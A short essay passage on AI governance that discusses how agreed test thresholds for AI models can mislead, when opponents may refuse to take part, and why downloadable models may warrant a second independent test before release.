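The procedure may also give a wrong answer more authority than it deserves. If the industry had adopted a loss limit of 0.89 in 2024, companies could have truthfully reported that they were obeying it, and o3 would still have passed. A clause that lets people reopen the question offers some protection, but if it is too permissive, the losing side will invoke it every time.

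Opponents may also refuse to take part. The American and Soviet governments had a reason to take part because they wanted a treaty, and car makers had one because they knew the EPA would set limits with or without them. AI companies and their critics in Europe are in roughly the same position as the car makers. In the United States, federal testing is voluntary, so a side that expects to lose can decline to agree on a test. Legislators could change that by setting a stricter default for companies that refuse.

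A right to reopen the question is least useful when anyone can download the model, because nobody can recall the copies. Opponents would therefore have good reason to demand a second, independent test before its release, even if they accept a single test for other models.
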